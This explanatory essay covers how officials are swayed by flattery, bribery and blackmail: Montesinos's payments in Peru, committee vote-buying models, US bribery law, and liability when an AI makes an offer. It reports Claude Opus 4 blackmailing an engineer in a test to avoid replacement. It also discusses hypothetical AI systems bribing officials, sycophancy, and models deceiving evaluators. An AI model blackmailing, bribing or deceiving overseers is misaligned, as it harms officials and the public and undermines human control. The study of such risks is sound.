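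The agency could also measure how much weight the system's favourable reports deserve. Suppose it investigates 40 past requests and finds that 20 were sound and 20 were not. If the system had supported 18 of the sound requests and 12 of the unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, meaning that the system was 1.5 times as likely to support a sound request as an unsound one. The official can use that figure regardless of how much she likes the system. With only 40 cases the estimate would be rough, and the agency would need to repeat the exercise after major updates, because a single update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic.

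## Bribery: the payments that captured Peru's institutions

Unlike a flatterer, a briber doesn't need the official to like him. Researchers rarely learn how large bribes are because both sides hide them, but Peru in the 1990s is an exception. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television channels. He made many of them sign receipts and filmed some of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid each group.

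### What Montesinos paid

Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990. He closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, but by 1995 Peru again had elections, opposition parties, courts and a private press. The records cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos mainly wanted to secure a third term for Fujimori. The constitution forbade a third term, but the judges on the National Elections Board let Fujimori stand.

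| Recipients | Typical bribe per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million, for all channels |

The figures for judges are the least certain, because the receipts don't show how often Montesinos paid them. He also bribed them with favours. One judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter, and Montesinos added a first-class air ticket. A tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

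Investigators later traced more than $200 million to Montesinos's foreign bank accounts. But McMillan told American RadioWorks that although people usually think of bribes as a way to get rich, Montesinos paid them to exercise power.

### Bargains that no court would enforce

Peru's courts would probably not have enforced Montesinos's bargains, so he needed other ways to make people keep them. One was to pay monthly. A legislator on $20,000 a month who changed his mind after three months would keep $60,000 but lose all later payments. McMillan and Zoido also found that Montesinos haggled when he could have made a final offer, and often gave way. He offered one congressman $5,000 a month, and agreed to $20,000 when the man said he would spend $5,000 in a week. Higher payments gave recipients more reason to continue the arrangement.

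His contract with the owners of Channel 2 was more elaborate. He would pay $500,000 at the start of each month, and they would give him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once the channel had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. In return for the payments, he could review each day's news before it went out, and the channel could not broadcast anything about politics without his written approval.

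Montesinos could also punish people. Channel 2's previous majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, broadcast reports in 1997 about torture by the intelligence service and about Montesinos's income. Ivcher later said that he had refused a bribe of $19 million. The government took away his Peruvian citizenship, so he could not legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to shareholders loyal to Montesinos. But this led to demonstrations in Lima and a resolution of condemnation in the US House of Representatives.

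### Why television cost more than Congress

Channel 4 alone received about five times as much as all the opposition legislators combined. McMillan and Zoido infer from this that television was the strongest check on the government, and give two reasons for the difference in payments.

The first is bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bribed 12 opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could refuse anyone who asked for too much. Similarly, he needed only three of the five judges to control a Supreme Court decision. Television was different because any one channel that refused his money could broadcast the story to the whole country.

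The second reason is that television could turn private suspicion into public knowledge. A citizen who learns of a government's crime has little reason to protest alone. She is more likely to act if she knows that many others have seen the same evidence, and that they know she has seen it too. Judges and opposition politicians also relied on the threat of public anger, which they could not rouse without the media.

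Television owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have swayed them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the channels were heavily in debt.

The inference is reasonable, but the prices are weaker evidence than they look. Legislators may have been cheap to bribe because many were willing to sell, whether or not Congress mattered much. Prices also reflect what the briber believes, and Montesinos made at least one serious mistake when he did not bribe Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers.

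The prices do show that an official is cheap to bribe if the briber can easily replace her with another. Peru's government had made judges easier to replace by moving 73% of them to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them. Montesinos also had some say in which judge heard a case in the lower courts. If the courts had assigned cases at random, he would have had to bribe most of the judges to be confident of the outcome of any one case.

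### How a bribe becomes blackmail

Montesinos filmed himself paying bribes, and the tapes helped him keep track of his dealings with more than 1,600 people. They also proved that the recipients had taken his money, so he could threaten anyone who turned against him. The tapes could also destroy Fujimori, so he could not safely dismiss Montesinos.

The hospital example shows how a recorded bribe makes the next one cheaper. Without any private benefit, the official's sum for approving the request was −6, so the first bribe has to be worth more than 6 to her. Suppose the briber records her accepting it and returns a month later with a similar request. If exposure would harm her by 10, and refusing would raise the chance of exposure by 50 percentage points, approving now spares her an expected harm of 5. A second bribe worth just over 1 is then enough. If exposure would harm her by more than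 12, the briber doesn't have to pay her anything.

An official who has taken one bribe would have to confess to it to report the briber, so an oversight body may want to treat her leniently if she comes forward. Peruvian prosecutors later took a similar approach, offering some of Montesinos's subordinates shorter sentences for testifying against him.

A tape of a bribe is limited as a threat because it also incriminates the briber. McMillan and Zoido point out that Montesinos could use his bribery tapes only if everything was already collapsing. His agents also filmed people in a brothel with hidden cameras. Those tapes avoided the problem because they showed only the victims, who reportedly included military officers.

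### The tape that Channel N broadcast

One tape showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, $15,000 to join Fujimori's party. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took the tape from his office, and it reached two opposition congressmen, one of whom showed it at a press conference on 14 September 2000.

Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, and warned them that if he fell, they would fall too. Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford cable. Kouri then said on television that the money was a personal loan from the head of the secret police, which probably made matters worse. The other channels soon showed the tape as well, perhaps because so many people had already heard about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

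Exposure does not always have this effect. In 2000, a Ukrainian opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma that included orders to manipulate votes, but Kuchma stayed in power despite large protests. Fujimori was already weaker because Peru's economy had been growing slowly and he had just won an election widely seen as rigged.

The tape was also better proof than earlier newspaper reports, which Montesinos had been able to deny. It might be less convincing today, since an official caught on film can claim the video is AI-generated.

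### Why a committee can be cheaper to bribe than one person

Requiring several officials to agree can defend against bribery, because the briber has more people to pay. However, *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) proves that an outsider can sometimes control a committee at almost no cost if he can pay more for a vote that decides the result.

Suppose five members vote on a bad proposal that needs at least three yes votes to pass. Each member loses 10 if it passes. The briber promises each member 11 for a yes vote that decides the outcome and 1 for any other yes vote. The table shows what one member gains or loses.

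| Yes votes among the other four | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Proposal fails: 0 | Proposal fails: +1 |
| 2 | Proposal fails: 0 | Proposal passes: −10 + 11 = +1 |
| 3 or 4 | Proposal passes: −10 | Proposal passes: −10 + 1 = −9 |

Voting yes leaves her better off by 1 however the others vote. The same is true of every member, so all five vote yes. The proposal would have passed even if any one member had voted no, so no vote was decisive and the briber pays each member only 1, or 5 in total. Each member ends up with −9. The briber would have had to pay a single official deciding alone more than 10, so bribing this committee costs less than half as much as bribing one official.

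Discussing the problem and agreeing to vote no won't help the members unless they can enforce the agreement, because each would still gain by breaking it. A 2004 working version of Dal Bó's paper suggests that disciplined political parties may help legislators enforce such agreements.

A briber can exploit the same weakness more crudely. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony that Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. A juror who believes this thinks her own vote is unlikely to matter, so she will accept a smaller bribe.

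Dal Bó's scheme depends on several assumptions. The members must believe the briber's promises, including the large ones he does not expect to have to pay. If exactly three members voted yes, all three votes would be decisive and he would owe 33. He must also be able to see how each member voted. The members must care about the result but not about how they themselves vote, and nobody else can be offering them money to vote no.

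The model also leaves out the risk that someone reports the bribe, and a committee offers some protection here. If each of five members has an independent 20% chance of reporting an offer, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will. Montesinos also did not get his majority for almost nothing, since he paid most of his legislators thousands of dollars every month. He did, however, buy two more votes than he needed, so that no single defector could end his majority. The model is best read as a warning about how poorly a committee can resist bribery when the briber's promises are credible and nobody reports the bribe.

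### Secret votes and their cost

If the members vote in secret, the briber can't tell whose vote was decisive. He can still promise to pay if the proposal passes, but then he has to compensate a majority in full with three payments of 11, so the cost rises from 5 to 33. This would stop many bribers, but not one who expected to gain 40 from the proposal, even though the members would together lose 50.

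A small committee should also announce only whether the proposal passed, because a result of 5–0 would reveal how everyone voted.

A drawback of secret votes is that the public can't tell which members approved a bad proposal. Public votes can also make bribery more expensive. Suppose each member would lose a further 5 in reputation if people saw her vote yes. The briber would have to add 5 to every promise, and the same scheme would cost him 30 instead of 5. With public votes, voters or an appointing authority could also remove the members who had voted badly and keep the honest ones.

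Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless public pressure on individual members is strong and well informed. In the three-member version of the model, public votes are as expensive to buy as secret ones when a member loses more than twice as much from voting the wrong way as from the decision itself. Public votes are probably better in a legislature, where members face re-election, but secret votes may be better on a technical safety board whose members the public has never heard of.

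Requiring unanimity also defeats the scheme. Every yes vote is then decisive, so the briber has to pay each of the five members 11, for a total of 55. A unanimity rule therefore makes it expensive to bribe a board into approving an AI system. But if the board must be unanimous to shut a system down, a briber who wants to keep it running has to win over only one member.

### Bribes backed by threats

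Montesinos offered Ivcher money first and punished him afterwards. Colombian drug cartels made the offer and the threat together, telling officials to choose between *plata* and *plomo*, silver and lead. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this combination of bribes and threats, where the threats include smear campaigns and legal harassment as well as violence.

In the model, an official who does a corrupt favour pays a cost c, which may be a guilty conscience or the risk of getting caught. A pressure group offers her a bribe b and threatens a punishment p if she refuses. With a wage of w, she accepts if

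w + b − c ≥ w − p, which simplifies to b ≥ c − p

If c is 10 and there is no threat, the bribe has to be 10. If the group can credibly threaten a punishment of 4, a bribe of 6 is enough. Small bribes are therefore poor evidence that outsiders have little influence, since the official may be accepting less because she fears punishment.

The threat also changes who becomes an official. Without it, an official who accepts a bribe of 10 also loses 10 by accepting, so her job is worth her wage. With the threat, the bribe is 6. She still loses 10 by accepting, which leaves her 4 worse off, and the punishment for refusing also leaves her 4 worse off. If the wage is 100, the job is now worth 96 to her. In the model, private work pays people according to their ability, so those who could earn between 96 and 100 there no longer apply.

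In 2002, Argentine banks that disliked regulators' decisions could easily take legal action against the regulators. Mario Blejer, the president of the central bank, asked Congress to give officials immunity, partly because he was struggling to recruit distinguished professionals. Congress refused, and he resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity can reduce corruption where courts are weak, because it protects honest officials from malicious charges. But it also protects corrupt officials from justified charges, so it makes less sense where courts work well.

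Higher pay could attract better candidates, but the model predicts that, at any given wage, officials will be less able if the group can threaten them. Protecting officials from the threats may be cheaper than raising their pay. The model assumes that the group's threats are credible and that it has all the bargaining power, so its predictions are least reliable for an official who can fight back.

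### Would an AI face the same limits?

The bribers in these cases were all human, but software can already do part of the job. In some online organisations, known as DAOs, members vote with digital tokens and software carries out many of the decisions. According to *DAO Discussion*, a thread on the forum of one such organisation, a buyer paid about $10,000 in April 2025 to use 19.3 million votes in an election to an oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The buyer's candidate still did not finish in the top three.

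Software can also make a briber's promises more credible. *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes a related scheme, devised by Andrew Miller, against systems that rely on many people voting honestly at the same time. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) presents a working prototype of a program for buying votes secretly, designed to pay people only if they vote as directed. It describes such programs as a realistic future threat, though not a current one.

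There is also some evidence about how AI models behave as officials. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested models in simulated government posts and scored 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse. The structure of the government affected the results more than the choice of model, except where models were already breaking rules at close to the maximum rate. An oversight body that replaced some of its officials with AI would therefore still need good rules about who can approve what.

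How well an AI could bribe officials is conjecture. A lack of money would probably limit it at first. Montesinos could draw on a secret state budget, and his bookkeeper said $8 million to $9 million a month was coming in by 2000. A developer can refuse to give its AI access to a bank account. But many of Montesinos's bribes were favours, and an AI that managed a hospital's contracts or recruitment could offer favours without spending its own money.

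An AI might find it easier to keep bribery secret because it would not need a bookkeeper who could leave with the evidence. But its developer may keep a log of everything it writes, which would make secrecy harder because evidence comparable to Montesinos's tapes would be in the developer's hands from the start. The log offers no protection if the AI can communicate outside it or if the developer wants the bribe to succeed.

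An official might also doubt that an AI could keep its promises. Promised monthly payments are worth little if the developer may replace the system before they are all made, and the official can't sue the system or complain to its boss. An automatic payment program would solve this for money, but not for a job or favour the system has to arrange later.

Time is the limit an AI seems least likely to share. Montesinos said he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and he spent about three weeks negotiating with one congresswoman. An AI system could negotiate with all 69 opposition members in the same afternoon, but that would also give 69 people the chance to report it.

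## Which kinds of influence the law forbids

Paying a legislator $20,000 a month, as Montesinos did in Peru, is clearly bribery. Many offers are harder to classify, and two US Supreme Court rulings have left some rewards for officials outside federal bribery law.

The main statute for federal officials, 18 U.S.C. 201, prohibits bribes and illegal gratuities. An official commits bribery if she corruptly accepts anything of value in return for being influenced in an official act, and she faces up to 15 years in prison. She accepts an illegal gratuity if she takes something of value for or because of an official act, even if it did not influence her, and she faces up to two years. The person who gives it can be guilty too. Other statutes punish blackmail and lying to the government, but no general law forbids flattery.

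### Gifts in return for meetings

Jonnie Williams gave Virginia governor Bob McDonnell and his wife more than $175,000 in gifts and loans. The gifts included designer clothing worth $20,000, a Rolex watch and $15,000 towards a daughter's wedding. Williams ran Star Scientific, which made a nutritional supplement from a compound found in tobacco, and he wanted Virginia's public universities to study the supplement.

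McDonnell arranged meetings for Williams, contacted other officials and hosted events at the Governor's Mansion. In February 2012, he emailed Williams about a $50,000 loan and, a few minutes later, asked his legal counsel to see him about the supplement. But Williams got little for his money. State officials testified that they did nothing to further the studies, and one aide sent Williams what she called a "polite blow-off" email.

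A jury convicted McDonnell, and the trial judge sentenced him to two years in prison. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously vacated the convictions. Prosecutors had used fraud and extortion statutes, but both sides had agreed to borrow the definition of an "official act" from section 201. The Court held that an official act must meet two conditions:

- It must concern a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, such as a lawsuit or an agency's ruling. "Virginia business and economic development" was too broad, but whether a state university would begin a study was specific enough.
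- The official must make a decision or take an action on that matter, or agree to do so. Setting up a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not enough by itself.

The jury instructions had not explained these limits, so the jury might have convicted McDonnell just for arranging meetings. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the evidence could support a new trial, rather than finding him innocent.

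The Court based this reading on the wording of the statute and on an earlier ruling that giving a speech or visiting a school is not an official act. It added that representative government depends on officials hearing from the people they serve. If arranging a meeting counted as an official act, a union that had once donated to a campaign might hesitate to ask for help with a plant closure. The Court also thought the government's reading was too vague to give officials fair warning and would involve federal prosecutors in setting standards for state politics.

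Under the ruling, bribery still covers more than making the final decision. An official commits bribery if, in return for something of value, she agrees to pressure a colleague into a decision, or to give advice that she knows will form the basis for one. The agreement need not be explicit, and she need not intend to keep it. If the hospital official worked for a federal agency, the law would apply to her for lifting the restriction, and to a junior colleague who sold a favourable technical assessment.

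It would not cover a colleague who accepted a watch only for arranging an hour between her and the developer. That hour could be valuable, since AI systems have changed survey participants' opinions in conversations of about 14 minutes. Access can also affect decisions even if no one makes a request. One university employee, who had never spoken to McDonnell about the supplement, listed arguments for and against studying it. Her first "pro" was that the governor would see the university as willing to work with local companies, and her first "con" was political pressure from him.

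The Court was right to protect meetings, for much the same reason that banning AI from making arguments would weaken oversight. But the law can protect meetings without also protecting gifts given to obtain them.

### A cheque after the decision

In 2013, while James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, the city awarded a local dealership, Great Lakes Peterbilt, two contracts for five rubbish trucks, worth about $1.1 million in total. The next year, the dealership paid Snyder $13,000. He said the money was for consulting, but prosecutors suspected it was a reward for the contracts. A jury convicted him under 18 U.S.C. 666, which covers state and local officials as well as the staff of private organisations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal assistance.

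Section 666 applies to anyone who "corruptly" accepts something of value "intending to be influenced or rewarded". In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this covers bribes but not gratuities. An official therefore violates Section 666 if she agrees to a payment before she acts, even if it arrives later, but not if nobody agreed to a reward until after she had acted.

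Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion gave six reasons:

- The text resembles the federal bribery offence, which uses the word "corruptly", more than the gratuity offence, which does not.
- Congress had originally borrowed the language of the gratuity offence, but replaced it in 1986.
- Federal law normally puts bribes and gratuities in separate provisions.
- Section 666 carries up to ten years in prison, so a local school board member could get five times the maximum sentence of a cabinet secretary for the same gratuity.
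- States and cities have their own rules on gifts.
- About 19 million state and local officials would have to guess whether a gift card or a steak dinner was a crime.

In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that "rewarded" plainly describes a payment for something already done. She argued that "corruptly" already excludes innocent gifts, because it requires an official to know that accepting the payment is wrong. She also noted that section 666 had the same ten-year maximum before 1986, when everyone agrees that it covered gratuities, which weakens the argument about sentences.

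The evidence Jackson describes shows how hard it can be to tell a gratuity from a bribe. Snyder had put a friend in charge of the bidding, and the friend wrote specifications that favoured the dealership Great Lakes Peterbilt. One of the trucks the city bought had sat on the dealership's lot for two winters. Soon after the second contract, Snyder went to the owners, said "I need money" and asked for $15,000. The trial court thought a jury could reasonably have inferred an agreement in advance. An official and a contractor who were careful never to discuss payment beforehand would leave less evidence and might commit no federal crime.

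The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Weakens Safeguards Against State Public Corruption* calls Snyder's conduct a textbook example of kickbacks, though it acknowledges that states can still punish such payments. Some do not, including Indiana, which has no general ban on gratuities to local officials and leaves the matter to cities. Snyder's city, Portage, never disciplined him.

A reward that nobody has promised can still influence an official who expects it. In the hospital example, the official's sum for approving was −6. Suppose the AI system has never offered her anything, but has found good jobs for nine of the last ten officials who approved its requests. If such a job is worth 7 to her, its expected value is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which raises her sum to +0.3, so she approves. A jury might infer an unspoken agreement from this pattern, but prosecutors would have to find it first. An AI system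 that dealt with hundreds of agencies could establish this kind of reputation much faster than a truck dealership could.

### Rules that need no proof of a bargain

Gift rules don't require proof of an agreement. Under 5 CFR 2635, employees of the US executive branch generally may not accept gifts from anyone who wants something from their agency, or gifts given because of their position. The exceptions include gifts worth $20 or less per occasion, up to $50 a year from one source, and gifts given because of a family relationship or personal friendship. The rules would forbid a federal employee to accept a Rolex from a company seeking her help, even if she did nothing in return. The usual penalty is disciplinary, and the criminal law still applies.

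Financial disclosure makes secret payments riskier. Senior federal officials must file public reports of their assets, income, debts and larger gifts, and many others in sensitive posts file confidential ones. A reader can then ask why a regulator owns shares in a company she regulates. Disclosure works less well against a promised job, because there may be nothing to report until the official takes it.

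Two criminal statutes deal with jobs more directly. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, an executive-branch official may not take part in a matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which she is negotiating a job. Under 18 U.S.C. 207, after leaving government she may never represent someone before it on a specific matter in which she took a substantial part. Some senior officials also have to wait a year or more before lobbying their old agency. These limits generally don't stop her from taking the job and advising her new employer behind the scenes.

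Conflict rules depend on a connection between the person who provides a benefit and the official's decision. An AI system could arrange a benefit from someone with no such connection. For instance, if it managed recruitment for a hotel chain, it could offer the official's son a job there. The chain would have no stake in hospital software, so a reviewer who checked the family's employers against her decisions would find nothing suspicious.

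### Is it an argument or a bribe?

Telling the hospital official that approval will speed up urgent security repairs is an argument, because the benefit goes to the public and follows from the decision itself. Offering her an advisory post is a bribe, because the benefit goes to her privately and has no natural connection with the decision. A useful test is whether she could include the benefit in her published reasons for approving, as she could with faster repairs but not with the salary from her new post.

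**A future job.** If the official agrees to approve in return for a job, she has taken a bribe, even if the job starts a year later. If the offer comes as a surprise after she has approved, it may be a gratuity. A federal official who accepted it because of her decision could go to prison, but section 666 would not apply to a state official who did the same. Snyder's claim that his $13,000 was a consulting fee shows how a job can disguise a simple payment. An oversight body should therefore ask what work the official will do and whether the employer would pay anyone else as much for it.

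A donation in exchange for approval can be a bribe even if the official gains no money, because the federal bribery offence covers benefits "for any other person or entity". For example, the system might offer £10,000 to a children's football club that she helps to run. The gratuity offence is narrower. The official must receive the benefit "personally", so a donation made afterwards as thanks may fall outside it. Jackson described a San Francisco building inspector who coached for a youth sports organisation. An engineer arranged for clients to donate to it, and sometimes mentioned a client's donation while asking the inspector for that client's final permit. The inspector admitted accepting illegal gratuities, although the donations went to the organisation.

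A donation to the public is harder to judge. Suppose the developer offers to pay for a new clinic if the official lifts the restriction. The official gains nothing privately, so this is not a bribe in the ordinary sense, but the offer is not evidence about whether the software is safe. An agency that accepted such offers would in effect be selling approvals for a good cause. It should refuse them, or at least have different people decide about the clinic and the software.

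**Free expert help.** An AI system can give an official expert help more cheaply than any human applicant could. If it helps her understand the system's own software, the help is part of its argument, though it may leave out awkward facts. If it prepares her tax return or coaches her daughter for university entrance, it has given her a private benefit. This benefit is hard to value. A human expert might charge $300 for the same work, but the rules do not generally treat benefits available to the public as gifts, and many people can use a chatbot free of charge. The number of hours of skilled work the system saved her would be a better test than its price. A simpler rule would bar officials from using a system for private purposes while they are deciding about it.

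Help with an official's ordinary work falls between permitted and forbidden influence. If an AI system clears a backlog of 300 inspection reports, the public benefits, but the official also no longer has to work evenings and may find it harder to refuse the system's next request. The agency should accept such help only under a contract that does not depend on her decisions.

### When an AI makes the offer

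Suppose the developer asks its AI system to get the restriction lifted, and the system offers the official the advisory post without anyone telling it to. If she accepts, she is still guilty of bribery. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that under UK law a person can be guilty even if nobody can convict whoever set the task. The federal bribery offence likewise doesn't specify who must provide the bribe.

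Section 666, however, refers to something of value "from any person". A state official's lawyer might argue that an AI system is not a person. Prosecutors would probably answer that the benefit came from the supplier or from whoever owned the account, and would have a good chance of winning. A legislature could easily remove the doubt by deleting those three words.

Bribery law is harder to apply to an AI that offers a bribe than to the official who accepts it. The offences apply to "whoever" offers a bribe, which in federal law includes people and companies but not software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and that it would also be difficult to hold a human founder responsible for what autonomous agents do. In Krook's analysis, if an agent commits a crime on its own initiative, neither the user nor the developer is criminally liable, because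 neither intended the crime.

If an AI bribes an official, prosecutors may be unable to hold the company behind it criminally responsible. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), criminal law can hold a corporation responsible only by attributing a culpable human's intent to it. After an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver. In an AI bribery case, the official could similarly be the only one put on trial.

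Other people may have helped unknowingly, such as a recruiter who sent the official a job offer that the system had drafted. The law calls such a helper an innocent agent. Krook gives the example of a man who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who unknowingly gave it to their child. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes Gabriel Hallevy's suggestion that an AI program could be the innocent agent, with the programmer or user as the real offender. This applies if a human told the system to offer a bribe. If nobody did, responsibility passes from the recruiter to the system, but not to any human.

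Lawyers have proposed ways to attribute intent to the developer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses an argument for using indirect intent, which covers results that someone foresees but does not aim for. The argument would be fairly strong if a developer released a system after repeatedly seeing it offer jobs to officials in tests, and weak if the offer came as a complete surprise to the developer.

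Civil law may reach further, because employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a principal, meaning the person an agent acts for, may be liable even when the agent departs from instructions. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. It also notes an apparent consensus that AI systems are not legal agents. A court that applied these rules by analogy would have to decide whether a system told to obtain approval had authority to offer a job, which the developer would surely deny.

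### Whom would a penalty deter?

Prison cannot deter a software system. The law could order its developer to delete or restrict it, but Krook finds holding AI agents themselves responsible unsatisfying in practice. A penalty is more useful if it falls on someone who can change how the system behaves.

Suppose a system sends officials 1,000 requests a year, five of which include an improper offer. The authorities detect one offer in five. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would prevent four of the five offers. If the law punishes only intentional bribery, the developer expects no penalty and has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the law instead fines the developer $5 million for each detected offer, regardless of intent, spending $2 million on the safeguard reduces its expected fines by $4 million a year, from $5 million to $1 million.

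Krook recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. Users and the people whom AI agents hire would also face it for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability seems fairer for developers than for users, who often cannot inspect or retrain a system. But a developer that expects a fine for every bribe offer it discovers has less reason to look for them. Lower fines for companies that report their own cases would help.

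Another approach is to build AI systems that refuse to break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the people the agents work for. Developers can train and test for this behaviour without settling whether a machine can have a guilty mind. According to *Superintelligence and Law*, an AI agent's actions can comply with the law or violate it whatever the agent's legal status.

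A system that only followed the law could still influence officials in ways the law fails to forbid. It could conclude from *McDonnell* that federal bribery law permits it to pay an official to arrange a meeting, and from *Snyder* that section 666 permits it to reward a mayor who had already helped it. Developers should therefore give their systems a stricter and simpler rule, never to offer or arrange a private benefit for an official who may decide something that concerns the system or its developer.

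### Rules on manipulation by AI

Some newer rules deal with AI influence itself. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

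- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with other parts of the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess several serious risks, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour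 in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

| Rule | Levers it covers | Protection for officials |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Deception, and flattery that seriously impairs judgement | The same as for everyone else |
| EU code of practice | Persuasion and deception, which could include flattery and selective truth | Names high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets |
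| Google DeepMind's threshold | Manipulation, including deception | Only where their decisions count as high-stakes |
| OpenAI's framework since April 2025 | None as a tracked category | None in particular |

None of these provisions is designed for bribery or blackmail, which do not necessarily impair an official's ability to make an informed decision. That leaves ordinary criminal law, which is hard to apply when no human intended the offer or the threat.

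Article 5(1)(a) is stronger against deception. The harm may fall on someone other than the person deceived, so the ban could apply if an AI system misled the hospital official and patients suffered. It also covers systems whose techniques distort behaviour, even if that was not the aim. *Manipulation and the AI Act* explains that the Act treats foreseeable outcomes as intended, and criticises this reasoning as circular. The approach still makes it harder for a developer to escape the ban by saying that it never wanted its system to deceive anyone.

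It will often be difficult to prove that the system changed the decision, as the ban requires, given how hard Akbulut and colleagues found it to link manipulative tactics to changes of mind. The Act may also not protect safety evaluators when they need it most, because it generally does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market. A model that deceived its developer's evaluators in order to be released would probably not break Article 5(1)(a).

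The code of practice comes closest to addressing officials specifically, since it mentions decision-makers as well as large populations. Developers who sign it agree to assess and reduce the risk, but signing is voluntary, and the code gives a deceived regulator no remedy.

OpenAI explained that it deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It reserves the framework for capabilities that could cause severe harm. This argument is reasonable for mass propaganda, which competes for attention with everything else people read, but much less convincing when the targets are officials. A model that persuades one evaluator to remove a safeguard on a dangerous system could contribute to severe harm without changing anyone else's mind. Restrictions on what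 users may do with a model also do little to stop a model from lobbying on its own behalf.

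## Blackmail: the Claude Opus 4 test and its successors

A model that acted on its own behalf might use blackmail as well as lobbying. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on tests and risks, for its Claude 4 models. In one test, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and it usually did.

### The engineer's affair

Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to company emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

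The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so more often when the emails implied that the new system did not share the model's values. Even when the new system was described as more capable and as sharing those values, the model used blackmail in 84% of runs. Earlier models did so less often, but still in a noticeable share of runs.

Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways to avoid replacement, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

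The engineer is in much the same position as the hospital official. In both cases, one person's decision blocks the system's goal, and the system has found something damaging in that person's mail.

The blackmail was easy to spot because Claude Opus 4 nearly always described what it was doing and made no attempt to hide it. Anthropic doubted that it was missing many subtler attempts, because it would have expected to catch at least a few moderately subtle ones. This argument is reasonable for Claude Opus 4, which also failed when testers told it to do harm discreetly, but it would be weaker for a more capable model.

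### Was the test too contrived?

Fortune (2025) reported that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". This was true in the fictional scenario, but the number of threats in ordinary use would also depend on how often such situations arise, which the test does not measure. Suppose an AI agent does a million jobs, and in one of every 100,000 it faces replacement, knows a secret it could use for blackmail and has no honest way to avoid being replaced. At a rate of 84%, those ten situations would produce about eight threats. If the situation arose in only one job in a billion, there would almost certainly be none.

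*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research into AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and some unknowingly prompted the animals to make the signs they were hoping for. Summerfield and colleagues think a blackmail experiment with a very similar plot has the same weakness, because it closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They accept that it shows models can produce blackmail, but think it reveals little about how likely models are to do so in less contrived circumstances.

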